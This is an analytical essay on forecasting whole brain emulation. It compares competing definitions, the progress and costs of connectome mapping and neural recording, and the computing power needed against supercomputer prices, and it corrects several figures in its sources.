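| Connectivity | Artificial; simple statistical rules; complex rules or a partial map; complete, verified connectome | Accurate connectome at the level of synapses |
| Neurons included | Small circuit; one or more brain areas; about the whole brain; about the whole body | About all neurons |
| Cell types | One; excitatory and inhibitory; some subclasses; diverse, possibly with non-neuronal cells | Cell type diversity |
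| Plasticity | None; short-term; more extensive; full, with connections growing and disappearing | Not on the list |
| Neuron model | Non-spiking units; point neurons; compartments | At least point neurons |
| Neuromodulation | None; one modulator; several; interacting systems with feedback | Not on the list |
| Timing | No real time; hundreds of milliseconds or slower; the timescale of spikes; microseconds | The timescale of spikes |

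A model that cannot learn anything can therefore qualify. Zanichelli and colleagues have a second set of scales for outputs, which cover the complexity of behaviour, personality, performance in unfamiliar situations, and learning over seconds, days or years. The minimum includes none of these either. The minimum is almost the reverse of Kurzweil's test, which ignores the wiring.

A model can also meet the minimum without being accurate, as Zanichelli and colleagues stress. They treat accuracy as a separate quantity, measured by how well the model's predictions match a real brain. For example, electron microscopes show which neurons connect, but reveal little about the molecules that set how strongly one neuron affects another. A modeller could therefore copy every connection correctly but guess the strengths badly, producing a minimal emulation whose activity looks nothing like the animal's.

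A month after the earlier edition, the project's leader, Schons, published a much higher standard in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*. He says that no official definition exists and proposes his own for a "biologically faithful" emulation. It requires neurons with many compartments, full growth and pruning of connections, interacting neuromodulators with feedback, non-neuronal cells and a virtual body. A forecaster who quotes "the 2025 definition" could mean either standard.

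### One fly, several verdicts

Suppose a laboratory builds a model of a fruit fly's brain that includes every neuron, wired according to an accurate connectome from one fly. The computer simulates each one as a spiking point neuron and updates it every millisecond. But all the neurons have identical cell properties, and the connections never change, so the model cannot learn.

| Definition | Result | Reason |
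|---|---|---|
| "Whole brain" at 90% or at 95% | Passes | It has all the neurons |
| Minimal emulation (Zanichelli and colleagues) | Fails | It has no diversity of cell types |
| Biologically faithful emulation (Schons) | Fails | It also lacks plasticity, compartments, neuromodulators and a body |
| Functional emulation (Sandberg and Bostrom) | May pass | It might produce basic fly-like activity |
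| Species generic emulation (Sandberg and Bostrom) | Fails | Flies learn |
| Individual emulation (Sandberg and Bostrom) | Probably fails | Another living fly is likely to be a closer match |

If the laboratory publishes in 2027, a forecaster who predicted a whole-brain fly model by that year can claim success based on the neuron count. A critic can reply that the model never learns, and both can cite a published definition. This hypothetical model is similar to existing ones, since Schons describes fly models that cover the whole brain with simple neurons and basic cell types.

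The model fails only one requirement of the 2025 minimum. It would arguably pass if the programmers sorted the neurons into a few dozen types and gave each type its own firing properties, even if its predictions got no better. That might take a few weeks. Getting from there to Schons's standard could take decades, and nobody has a trend curve for that progress.

### Which details matter

All these lists reflect their authors' judgement about which parts of biology a brain model needs. Zanichelli and colleagues acknowledge this and call the choice a strictly empirical question. Their candidates include hormones, signalling molecules that drift between cells, direct electrical connections called gap junctions, and glial cells. Glial cells are the brain's non-neuronal cells, so a threshold of 90% or 95% of neurons doesn't count them. At the meeting described in Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole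 Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), the neuroscientist Renaud Jolivet complained that earlier speakers had ignored glia. He put glia at 80% of the cells in the cortex and said that scientists lacked computational models of what they do.

Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, give evidence both for and against including more biological detail in an emulation. The COMT gene codes for an enzyme that breaks down dopamine in the front of the cortex, and researchers have linked a common variant of the gene to better working memory. A model that includes only wiring cannot represent that difference. But scientists can already predict the spiking of single cells quite well, which makes the cellular level a plausible place to start. Other processes, such as the control of local blood flow, may have no effect on behaviour detectable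 without a special test.

Koene had raised a more basic problem eleven years earlier. In MIRI's *Randal Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), he said the people involved in the Oxford workshop mostly agreed that its report was not a real roadmap, because it dealt almost entirely with collecting data on structure. The report did not explicitly address system identification, which means working out how an unknown component behaves from its inputs and outputs. He considered this fundamental to the question of what level of detail an emulation needs. He seems right, because a modeller can leave out the proteins inside a synapse only after finding a simpler rule that predicts what the synapse does.

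Zanichelli and colleagues propose measuring wiring, activity and molecules in the same animals, using worms, larval zebrafish and flies, to find out which of these measurements a good model needs. This seems the right experiment, but Schons warns that generalising from millimetre-sized animals to larger brains is speculative.

An error about the required level of detail can distort a forecast more than an error about the number of neurons. If the target rises from a million neurons to ten million, the forecaster adds 3.3 doublings on the same curve. If it moves from level 4 to level 7, laboratories have to measure proteins as well as wiring, so the forecaster needs a new starting value and growth rate for a different technology.

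### Setting the target with a test

A defender of dated forecasts could reply that none of this has to be settled first. The Wright brothers did not need to list which features of birds were necessary for flight, because anyone could see whether their machine flew. Similarly, someone could set a test and a pass mark, and let the builders include whatever details they need to pass. Carboncopies, the foundation to which Linssen and Koene belong, similarly says that the goals of an emulation determine the resolution it needs.

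Linssen and Koene give the most detailed version of this. They define fidelity as how closely the model's behaviour corresponds to that of the original individual, or of a typical brain, and would measure it with two kinds of test. Tests on the network compare features such as firing rates, intervals between spikes, correlations between neurons and responses to stimuli. Tests on the whole emulation use psychological methods such as mazes, memory tasks, language tests and questions about personal memories. The emulation should match the original's scores rather than beat them, so an emulation of someone with dyslexia should have dyslexia too.

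The diary example shows why such a test must include situations that the builders did not use to fit the model. A program can do well on familiar questions by learning statistical patterns in past answers. The examiners would have to keep some recordings and tasks secret until the model was finished.

A test is harder to pass by imitation if researchers deliberately disturb the brain's activity. With optogenetics, they make chosen neurons sensitive to light and then switch them on or off. Two models with different connection strengths may both reproduce a recording of undisturbed activity, because such recordings often don't contain enough information to tell the models apart. If researchers silence one group of neurons, the models may predict different results, which can be checked against the animal's response. Zanichelli and colleagues want evaluations to include both such disturbances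 and behaviour in a body, and note that the field has no standard for either.

The test also needs a pass mark. Linssen and Koene admit that nobody has agreed on which tests to include or what scores would be adequate, and they regard even a comprehensive set as necessary but not sufficient. Sandberg and Bostrom's definitions suggest two possible marks, both measurable in principle. One would require the model's errors to be no larger than the differences between two runs of the same experiment on the same animal. The other would require the model to be closer to that animal than any other member of the species is. The pass mark also needs a duration, since a fly model without learning might do well for a minute and badly after a day.

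At the 2023 workshop, one group proposed to find the simplest suitable set of neurons, upload it, check that a memory had survived, and measure how good the copy was before trying anything larger. The other participants voted to give the proposal second place and a $2,000 grant.

A test like this would settle whether someone had succeeded, and in that respect it answers Myers better than any list of biological features. But the builders could not use it to decide beforehand what to record. If a fly model fails because the scan left out the proteins, the laboratory can scan another fly, but it cannot rescan a particular person's brain, because the brain was sliced up for the first scan.

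## Mapping and recording brains: present values and rates of growth

Whatever level of detail an emulation turns out to need, its builders will want a map of the brain's neurons and connections, and probably recordings of neural activity. Laboratories have done both for decades and tracked their progress, which provides the baseline Myers asked for. But they have measured several different things, and the resulting dates range from about 2030 to the 2190s.

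### How laboratories make a connectome

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that connect them. To make one, technicians stain a preserved brain, cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each section with an electron microscope. Software then stacks the photographs into a three-dimensional image, traces the outline of each neuron from one section to the next, and marks the synapses.

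The software sometimes mistakenly splits one neuron into several pieces or merges pieces of different neurons into one. The finest branches are less than 200 nanometres wide and can run through thousands of sections, so errors can occur in many places. People then find and correct the errors, a step called proofreading.

In *Autoproof*, Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025) called the cost of manual proofreading the current bottleneck. In June 2026, Brown, Farkas and colleagues still described proofreading as the rate-limiting step in *ConnectomeBench2*. Both groups want to automate it. The second group collected more than 700,000 expert proofreading decisions on mouse, human, zebrafish and fly tissue and trained a single model on them.

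### What laboratories have mapped so far

In September 2026, Berg, Beckett and colleagues published *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*, which maps the wiring of the 166,700 neurons in a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. MRC LMB, one of the laboratories involved, calls it the largest whole-brain connectome to date in its announcement, *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. According to the preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, seven microscopes took 13 months to image 0.082 cubic millimetres of tissue, and proofreading took about 44 person-years. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about half an hour per neuron.

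"Complete" here means that the proofreaders checked every fragment with more than 100 synaptic connections and are confident that they have essentially all the traceable neurons. The synapses are less certain because software found them. About 18% of the connections it marked were false, and it missed about 19% of the real ones.

The table compares the fly with the four other animals that Zanichelli and colleagues cover, and updates the fly and zebrafish entries.

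| Animal | Neurons | Mapped in enough detail to see synapses | Recorded at the same time, neuron by neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | About ten complete connectomes | about 150, or half |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 to 140,000 | Whole brain imaged and traced by software, proofreading unfinished | about 80% of the brain |
| Fruit fly | 166,700, with nerve cord | Complete | tens of thousands |
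| Mouse | 70 million | 1 mm³, or 0.2% of the brain, mostly not proofread | about 1 million, or 1.4% |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 mm³, or 0.00008% of the brain, with 104 neurons proofread | small patches, in patients |

The zebrafish will probably be the next whole brain on the list. Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire* describes a joint project with Harvard and Google to map a six-day-old fish whose brain activity the researchers had already recorded. Proofreaders are partway through about 35 person-years of work, or again about half an hour per neuron. Another map, *Fish1* (2025), covers the brain and part of the spinal cord of a seven-day-old fish and contains more than 180,000 cell bodies. Estimates of a larval zebrafish's neuron count therefore differ, but by less than one doubling, which hardly affects a forecast.

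The mouse sample contains about 120,000 neurons and, according to Princeton University (2025), more than half a billion connections, but it is much less finished than its size suggests. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, the paper that presents the sample, says that a complete segmentation still needs extensive proofreading. The next projects aim for 10 mm³, about 2% of a mouse brain.

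The earlier edition of Zanichelli and colleagues' report gives two conflicting figures for the human sample's share of the brain, 0.00007% and 0.000001%. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (Collins, Huffman and Koene, 2024) puts the volume of a human brain at about 1.2 million mm³. The one-cubic-millimetre sample is therefore 0.000083% of the brain, so the larger figure is about right and the smaller is too low by a factor of about 80. A forecaster who used the smaller figure would add more than six unnecessary doublings.

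Even with the right share, the human starting value depends on what one counts. The sample is 20 doublings short of a whole brain by volume, and 22 by number of neurons, of which it contains about 16,000. If only the 104 proofread neurons count, the gap is almost 30 doublings.

### How fast the maps are growing

An obvious measure of progress is the number of neurons in the largest whole-brain connectome. The first connectome, of the worm's 302 neurons, appeared in 1986. The number doubled 9.1 times in the 40 years between that and the male fly connectome, or once every 4.4 years. A human brain is another 19 doublings away, and at that rate would be reached in about 2109.

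Growth has been extremely uneven around that average. A whole insect brain, that of a fruit fly larva with 3,000 neurons, followed in 2023, so the doubling time over those 37 years was about 11 years. A year later another group completed the brain of an adult female fly, with about 140,000 neurons, which is five and a half doublings. The male fly, two years after that, added only a quarter of a doubling. Growth is uneven partly because whole brains come only in the sizes that animals have. The mouse, one of the field's next targets, has about 420 times as many neurons as the fly, so a graph of completed brains could stay almost flat for years, even if the work were going well, and then jump.

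Imaging speed is a steadier measure, because a laboratory can report it before completing a project. Collins and colleagues compare three electron microscope systems. In 2020, a group imaged 1 mm³ in six months with six microscopes that cost $250,000 each. In 2024, another group projected that four improved microscopes, at $500,000 each, would image the same volume in 37 days, including downtime. The projected system would image 3.7 times as much tissue per day for each dollar spent on microscopes, equivalent to a doubling every 2.1 years.

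At the 2024 speed, $100 million of these microscopes would image a mouse brain in about a year and a human brain in about 2,400 years. Reducing the human figure to ten years would take eight more doublings, which gives a date of about 2041. But the doubling rate comes from two systems, one of which had only a projected speed. A third system, with 61 electron beams and a price of $4 million, imaged less tissue per dollar than the 2020 microscopes, so a forecast that used it as the endpoint would show imaging getting more expensive.

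More spending can also replace some of the doublings, as it did in the genome project. Ten billion dollars' worth of the 2024 microscopes would image a human brain in about 24 years, even with no improvement in the technology.

Collins and colleagues estimate that the raw images of a human brain would take up 206 exabytes (206 million terabytes), which would cost about $2.3 billion to store at 2023 disk prices. Zanichelli and colleagues give 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, roughly ten times as much. Most of the difference comes from the resolution. The smallest dot is 18 nanometres across in the first estimate and 10 in the second, and halving the width means eight times as many dots. Researchers have already compressed such images by up to 128 times with little harm to the tracing, so storage looks like one of the easier problems.

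### The price of a neuron

The most often cited trend is the fall in cost. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the 1986 worm map cost $16,500 per neuron in today's money and recent zebrafish projects cost roughly $100 per neuron. The cost per neuron therefore halved 7.4 times in 39 years, or once every 5.3 years.

Forecasting a date for a human brain also requires a budget. Zanichelli and colleagues' later summary uses thresholds of $1 billion for a mouse connectome and $100 billion for a human one, or about $14 and $1.16 per neuron. If the price per neuron halves every 5.3 years, it reaches the mouse threshold in about 2040, the human threshold in about 2059 and one dollar in about 2060. With a human budget of $10 billion, the human date moves to the 2070s.

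Yet the same summary shows the cost falling to about a dollar per neuron by 2030. To fall that far from $100 in 2025, the cost would have to halve every nine months, seven times as fast as it has on average since 1986. The 2030 figure therefore makes sense only as a prediction that new methods will replace the old ones within a few years, not as an extrapolation of the historical trend.

| Quantity | Latest value | Rate | Gap to a human brain | Implied date |
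|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the largest whole-brain connectome | 166,700 (2026) | Doubles every 4.4 years | 19 doublings | about 2109 |
| Tissue imaged per dollar of microscope | A human brain in 2,400 years for $100 million (2024, projected) | Doubles every 2.1 years | 8 doublings, to finish in ten years | about 2041 |
| Cost per neuron, past trend | about $100 (2025, estimated) | Halves every 5.3 years | 6.4 halvings, to fit $100 billion | about 2059 |
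| Cost per neuron, projected | about $100 (2025, estimated) | Halves every nine months | 6.4 halvings, to fit $100 billion | about 2030 |

A similar jump occurred when the price of sequencing fell sharply after 2007, so the date of 2060 isn't especially reliable just because it is based on 39 years of history. But in October 2007 the faster sequencing machines were about to go into routine use, whereas most of the equivalent methods for brains are at an earlier stage.

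The zebrafish figure of $100 per neuron also has two problems. Proofreading is unfinished, so the latest point on the curve is partly a forecast. Neurons also differ in size. A larval zebrafish has at least 1.2 million neurons per cubic millimetre, while a human brain averages about 72,000, so each human neuron comes with at least 17 times as much tissue to image and trace. A human connectome would cost $8.6 trillion at the zebrafish cost per neuron, but about $150 trillion at the zebrafish cost per cubic millimetre. The higher estimate needs four more halvings to reach the same budget, which at the historical rate adds 22 years and moves the date from 2059 to about 2081.

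The true penalty probably lies between the two. In 2023 the research funder Wellcome estimated that proofreading a mouse brain with existing technology might take 100,000 person-years. That is nearly three hours per neuron, five to six times as long as a neuron takes in a fly or a fish.

### A mouse brain for $21 billion or for $100 million

Wellcome's 2023 report is the best-known estimate of what a mammalian connectome would cost. According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, the report estimates that imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million, with 20 electron microscopes running for about five years. Human proofreading would then cost $7 billion to $21 billion, and the whole project would take up to 17 years. Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains* summarises the same report as about 15 years and $10 billion, which is within the range but doesn't show how wide it is.

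E11 Bio (2024) also adapts Wellcome's figures and adds $800 million for aligning the images and tracing the neurons by software. It says that proofreading accounts for more than 95% of the total, but on its own numbers the share is between 86% and 95%. Its proofreading figures are also not quite consistent, since $2 billion a year for 7 to 15 years comes to $14 billion to $30 billion, not the $7 billion to $21 billion it gives. E11 Bio is a nonprofit that develops a replacement for manual proofreading, so it has a reason to emphasise the cost. But proofreading is clearly the largest cost. In *Connectome quality converges predictably to reveal optimal stopping points during proofreading*, Martinez, Matelsky and colleagues (2026), who work on a different part of the problem, also call it the dominant one.

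*Building Brains on a Computer* says that emulation seemed absurd to its author after reading about Wellcome's estimate, but that a mouse connectome now seems possible in about five years for $100 million. That is $1.43 per neuron, close to the one dollar per neuron claimed for 2030.

Expansion microscopy lets researchers see details in brain tissue that would otherwise require an electron microscope, using a faster light microscope. Technicians soak the tissue in a polymer that swells and pulls it apart evenly, to about twenty times its original width. The method also preserves proteins, so researchers can label the molecules that electron microscopes mostly miss.

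Protein barcodes help software trace neurons. Researchers deliver a set of proteins into the tissue so that each neuron gets its own combination, then stain the proteins with coloured antibodies. If the software loses track of a neuron at a damaged section, it can look for the same colours on the other side of the gap. In an electron micrograph, the branches are thin and grey, so the software can match them only by shape.

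PATHFINDER, which Google Research released in May 2025, automates much of the proofreading. It proposes ways to join fragments and checks whether each result has a plausible shape for a neuron. Its developers tested it on axons, the long output fibres of neurons, in a sample of mouse cortex. They reported a tenth as many errors as the best earlier software made, and up to 84 times as much tissue proofread per hour as earlier estimates had assumed.

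The 84-fold improvement also depends on its baseline. Asimov Press gives the new speed as 67,200 cubic microns an hour, which implies an old speed of 800. At the old speed, a mouse brain would have taken about 310,000 working years, three times Wellcome's estimate of 100,000. At the new speed it takes about 3,700, a 27-fold improvement on Wellcome's estimate. Wellcome's lower cost estimate implies about $70,000 per person-year, so the remaining 3,700 years of work would cost $260 million.

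PATHFINDER alone therefore cannot bring the cost of mapping a mouse brain down to $100 million. The barcodes would have to remove most of the remaining proofreading, and expansion microscopy would have to make imaging much cheaper than Wellcome's figure of $200 million or more. Each step is plausible, but nobody has yet combined them on a large volume. Collins and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there was no high-throughput system for mapping connectomes by expansion microscopy. One group had traced neurons densely in tissue expanded sixteenfold. Other groups had imaged whole expanded mouse brains quickly, but at a lower resolution, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

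Expansion can also distort the gel over long distances, and the gel can tear during handling. A human brain expanded 24 times would be more than three and a half metres long, so technicians would have to cut it up and could lose tissue at every cut. Zanichelli and colleagues list viral barcoding among the prototypes that deserve funding, but it may not suit the brains most often discussed for emulation, because viruses can deliver barcodes only to living cells. Someone who wanted a barcoded copy of their brain would need the treatment before they died.

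| Figure | Status |
|---|---|
| Worm: $16,500 per neuron | Achieved in 1986, cost estimated later |
| Male fly: 166,700 neurons, 44 person-years of proofreading | Achieved |
| Larval zebrafish: about $100 per neuron, about 35 person-years | Estimated, with proofreading under way |
| PATHFINDER: 67,200 cubic microns an hour | Reported from tests on mouse cortex |
| Mouse: $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading, up to 17 years in all | Projected in 2023 |
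| Mouse: $100 million in about five years | Projected |
| $1 per neuron by 2030 | Projected |

At PATHFINDER's speed, proofreading a human brain would still take almost nine million working years. Most of this work may be unnecessary. Martinez and colleagues found that some overall properties of a connectome stabilise predictably as proofreaders correct it, so a laboratory could judge when further corrections would make little difference. That would reduce the proofreading needed, at least for research on how networks are organised, but emulating an individual might require the remaining corrections as well.

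### Electrodes and calcium imaging

A connectome shows which neurons connect, but to see what they do, researchers have to record them in a living animal. One of the two main methods uses an electrode, a fine conductor inserted into the brain to pick up the voltage changes of neurons near its tip. It can time each spike to the millisecond. The latest probes carry many recording sites, but they sample only the cells along their path, and even the largest recordings reach several thousand neurons at once.

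Calcium imaging records the activity of neurons with light. Calcium flows into a neuron when it fires, so researchers genetically modify an animal to make its neurons produce a protein that glows more brightly when calcium arrives, then film the glow through a microscope. This method has recorded about a million neurons at once in the mouse cortex. But calcium rises and falls much more slowly than voltage, and microscopes typically film large populations at 1 to 30 frames a second, so a burst of several spikes can look like one flash.

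A newer method, voltage imaging, uses proteins that respond directly to a neuron's voltage. Researchers have recently used it to film close to tens of thousands of neurons in larval zebrafish, fast enough to see spikes, but only for short periods.

No laboratory has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. This is true even of the worm, which has only about 300 neurons, although microscopes can film a million neurons in a mouse. The worm bends as it moves, which makes each cell hard to track. The number of neurons is also only one measure of a good recording. In the recordings that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, researchers filmed about 150 neurons in the worm's head for 16 minutes per animal, at fewer than two frames a second.

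### How long it would take to record every neuron

In 2011 the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording plotted how many neurons were recorded at once in each of 56 studies from the previous five decades. The number doubled about every 7.4 years. Stevenson Lab's *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording* continues the count for electrode recordings and still gives a doubling time of about seven years.

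Other estimates of the doubling time are shorter. The neuroscience blog xcorr reports that Stevenson had updated his figure to six years. The blogger then refitted the electrode data with a model that gives more weight to studies with many neurons, which are mostly recent, whereas the usual method weights all studies equally. The new model gave a doubling time of 4.5 years. When the blogger also allowed the growth rate to increase over time, the present doubling time was 3.6 years. Stevenson repeated the analysis with slightly different assumptions and got between 4.5 and 5.6 years.

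So analysts have estimated doubling times from 3.6 to about 7 years using largely the same history. Recent studies seem to show faster growth than the early ones, so a forecaster has to decide whether to project the long-run average or the recent rate. For calcium imaging, xcorr estimated a doubling time of just under two years. This estimate is less reliable because the statistical model failed to settle on a value for how widely the studies scatter. The blogger set that value by hand and warned that new data could change the estimates a great deal.

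By the formula, going from 1 million neurons to the 86 billion in a human brain takes 16.4 doublings, or 57 years at 3.5 years per doubling. Starting from 10,000 neurons, a generous figure for electrodes, it takes 23 doublings, or 170 years at 7.4 years per doubling.

| Starting count | Doubling time | Years to 86 billion | Date, from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million (imaging) | 2 years (imaging) | 33 | 2059 |
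| 1 million (imaging) | 3.5 years (electrodes, recent rate) | 57 | 2083 |
| 10,000 (electrodes) | 3.5 years (electrodes, recent rate) | 81 | 2107 |
| 10,000 (electrodes) | 7.4 years (electrodes, 2011 estimate) | 170 | 2196 |

The growth rate matters more here than the starting value. The 170-year forecast is 113 years longer than the 57-year one. The slower doubling accounts for 64 of those years, and the smaller starting count accounts for the other 49.

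The 57-year forecast also takes its starting value from one technology and its growth rate from another, so it does not extend any measured trend. Someone could still defend it as a cautious guess that imaging will slow to the pace of electrodes. Putting both methods on a single curve is worse. If a forecaster plots electrode counts up to several thousand neurons and then continues with the million neurons of calcium imaging, the switch adds seven or eight doublings at once. This raises the fitted growth rate, although neither method has improved any faster. The recording of each neuron is also much poorer at the end of the curve than at the start.

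Zanichelli and colleagues suggest a common unit for comparing electrodes with film. They multiply the number of neurons by the number of useful measurements of each per second, capped at 200 to limit how much the speed of electrodes counts. An electrode recording of 5,000 neurons then scores 1 million measurements a second, and a film of a million neurons at 5 frames a second scores 5 million. The film covers 200 times as many neurons but scores only 5 times as high.

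A full recording of a human brain scores about 17 trillion in the common unit, 22 doublings above the film. The published growth rates differ. According to the earlier edition, effective bandwidth has increased about a hundredfold since 2008, doubling every 2.6 years. According to the later summary, data acquisition has grown roughly fivefold per decade since the 1980s, doubling every 4.3 years. The 22 doublings would take about 56 years at the first rate and about 94 at the second. Growth may have sped up since 2008, or the two figures may measure somewhat different things.

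All of these forecasts assume that the counts can keep doubling until they cover a whole human brain, though light scatters in tissue and a living brain has room for only a limited number of probes. The unit also leaves out how long a recording lasts. Zanichelli and colleagues note that the longest recordings in every animal are at least 100 to 1,000 times shorter than its lifetime.

### Whether an emulation needs every neuron recorded

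Recording all 86 billion neurons may be the wrong target. The most discussed proposal starts with a preserved brain, which has no activity to record. If emulation required a recording of every neuron in that particular brain, someone would have to make it while the person was alive, and the full 33 to 170 years would apply.

Zanichelli and colleagues propose a way around this. They expect recording whole mammalian brains to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future, while mapping faces no comparable barrier because a laboratory can work on dead tissue for as long as it needs. They would use the combined measurements they propose for worms, zebrafish and flies to learn how a neuron's structure and molecules determine its behaviour, then apply what they learn to maps of larger brains. They would check the predictions against recordings from a sample of neurons in the larger brain.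 The xcorr blogger similarly suggests that neuroscientists may get most of the understanding they want from far less than full coverage.

This is a sensible strategy, and if it works, the dates in the table above become irrelevant to emulation. But although researchers know how many neurons a human brain has, they don't yet know how many recordings they would need to learn the rules well enough, how long the recordings would have to be, or which animals they would have to come from. Present methods could be enough, or researchers could need recordings of types of neuron that only large brains have.

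The Janelia zebrafish dataset should provide some of the first evidence from a vertebrate, because researchers have matched recorded activity to wiring, cell by cell, for an entire brain. Other laboratories can already apply to use the data, but they may not submit papers about it before December 2027.

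## Computing power: how much is needed and how much exists

Once a laboratory has a map of a brain and rules for how its neurons behave, it needs a computer that can run the model. Computing has a longer and more consistent record of exponential growth than microscopes or electrodes, and Kurzweil bases his dates mostly on that record. A forecaster can estimate when a given amount of computing will be affordable, but it is harder to estimate how much an emulation needs.

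The usual unit of computing power is the floating-point operation per second, or FLOP/s. A floating-point operation is an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a format like scientific notation. A petaflop is 10^15 operations a second, and an exaflop is 10^18. Open Philanthropy used this measure to ask how much computing would be enough for any cognitive task a human can perform, but cautioned that it is narrow. A computer also needs enough memory to hold the state of every neuron and synapse, and enough bandwidth to move that data in and out of the processor. A large brain model won't fit on one chip, so the links between chips have to be fast as well.

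### Counting the operations

The demand is the product of three numbers:

**operations per second = parts in the model × operations per update × updates per second**

Synapses usually account for most of the computing power needed to emulate a brain. Simulating a point neuron takes about five operations per millisecond, so 100 billion of them take 5 × 10^14 operations a second. But a human brain may have 10^15 synapses. If a program updates each synapse a thousand times a second, and each update takes ten operations, the synapses take 10^19 operations a second, or 20,000 times as many as the neurons.

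Sandberg and Bostrom, who wrote the 2008 roadmap at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, did this for most of their levels of detail. The last two columns give the year in which they expected $1 million to buy enough processing power. They assumed a tenfold improvement every 6.4 years for the cautious dates, as with ordinary computers, and every 3.7 years for the optimistic ones, a rate they took from supercomputers.

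| Level | Parts × operations × updates per second | Operations per second | Memory (terabytes) | Cautious | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Groups of neurons | 10^13 × 1 × 10^2 | 10^15 | 50 | 2023 | 2008 |
| 4. Spiking neurons | 10^15 × 10 × 10^3 | 10^18 | 8,000 | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 10^15 × 10^3 × 10^4 | 10^22 | 10,000 | 2068 | 2033 |
| 6. Metabolites | 10^18 × 10^3 × 10^4 | 10^25 | 10^6 | 2087 | 2044 |
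| 7. Proteins | 10^19 × 10^3 × 10^4 | 10^26 | 10^7 | 2093 | 2048 |
| 8. States of protein complexes | 10^20 × 10^3 × 10^4 | 10^27 | 10^8 | 2100 | 2052 |
| 9. Locations of complexes | 10^21 × 10^3 × 10^6 | 10^30 | 10^9 | 2119 | 2063 |
| 10. Single molecules | 10^25 × 10^3 × 10^15 | 10^43 | 3 × 10^14 | 2201 | 2111 |

Two of these rows seem to contain errors. The factors for level 4 multiply to 10^19, not 10^18, which moves the dates to about 2048 and 2023. For level 5, Sandberg and Bostrom say a compartment takes 1,000 operations per millisecond, but their total is based on 1,000 operations per step, with ten steps per millisecond. The stated rate would give a total of 10^21.

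Kurzweil's higher estimate is also 10^19, but he uses different assumptions. He assumes 10^16 synaptic transactions a second and 1,000 calculations for each, according to Rathi's *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022). Sandberg and Bostrom's level 4 has 100 times as many updates, each needing a hundredth as many calculations. The two totals agree only because these differences cancel out, so the agreement is weak evidence that either is right. Kurzweil gets his lower figure, 10^16, by arguing that existing models of brain regions need far less computation than a count of their neural components would suggest.

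Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the computing power needed for two fairly simple models. One uses point neurons, with synapses whose effect rises and fades after each spike. The other divides each neuron into five compartments with ion channels, and its synapses briefly weaken or strengthen with use. Neither model can form lasting memories. The second includes the kind of detail in level 5, but it needs much less computing power than Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate for that level because they assumed about 10,000 compartments per neuron.

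Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain takes 0.3 million to 4 million operations a second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per neuron. For 70 million neurons, that comes to roughly 0.1 petaflops and 1 to 2 terabytes. Their later summary gives the same memory but 5 to 10 petaflops, which is 50 to 100 times as much computing power. For a human brain, the summary gives about 10 exaflops and 1 to 3 petabytes.

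The discrepancy may come from how the software updates the synapses. A time-based program updates every synapse at every step, typically ten thousand times a second. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it, which Zanichelli and colleagues expect to reduce the arithmetic by a factor of roughly a hundred. At a two-year doubling time, a hundredfold reduction is equivalent to about 13 years of hardware progress.

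Builders might not get that saving. A neuron with 10,000 inputs, each firing once a second, receives a spike every tenth of a millisecond on average. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore expected the two methods to run at about the same speed. Models with ion channels are also hard to convert, because their voltages change continuously between spikes.

### What the machines can do, and what they cost

El Capitan, an American supercomputer, runs at 1.74 exaflops and has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory. Machines of its class typically cost about $600 million. AI companies' clusters do more arithmetic, though with less precise numbers. xAI's Colossus, with the 100,000 chips it had when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote, could in theory exceed 100 exaflops using 16-bit numbers, whereas supercomputer rankings use 64-bit ones. Companies have built larger clusters since.

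On paper, El Capitan has enough memory to meet the 2025 estimate for a human brain, but only about a sixth of the required computing speed. Colossus has ten times the required speed. But both are far short of level 5 as the roadmap defines it.

These machines also provide a check on the roadmap's dates. At El Capitan's price, $1 million bought about 2.9 petaflops in 2024. The cautious curve implies 1.4 petaflops for that year, so it was about two years too pessimistic, a very good result for a forecast made 16 years earlier. The optimistic curve implies about 21 exaflops, roughly 7,000 times too high.

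The optimistic curve started too high and rose too fast. It begins with a petaflop for $1 million in 2008, and a footnote cites Roadrunner, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that reached 1.7 petaflops that year. But Roadrunner cost about $100 million, so at that price $1 million bought only 0.017 petaflops, about 60 times less than the curve assumed. From Roadrunner to El Capitan, performance per dollar rose about 170-fold in 16 years, ignoring inflation, which means it doubled every 2.2 years. The optimistic curve doubles every 1.1 years.

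Kurzweil's figures, covering roughly the same period, show a doubling every 16 months. Part of the difference is probably due to hardware, since cheap graphics chips have improved faster than whole supercomputers, especially at low precision. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom noted a debate over whether graphics chips cost as little as 20 cents per billion operations a second. At that price, $1 million would have bought 5 petaflops, several hundred times the computing power it bought with Roadrunner. Projecting an exponential fit to computing data, as Sandberg did in his 2014 model, requires choosing which machines to include, and that choice affects both the starting value and the growth rate.

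Kurzweil expected a thousand dollars to buy 10^16 calculations per second by about 2020. At the price of the supercomputer El Capitan, a thousand dollars buys about 3 × 10^12, nearly 12 doublings short. Graphics chips narrow the gap if less precise arithmetic is acceptable, but they don't close it. Rathi ignored price when he judged in December 2021 that the prediction had come true. He cited the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which ran at around 10^18 calculations per second, but conceded that such hardware was not yet commonplace.

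### What an unknown level of detail does to the date

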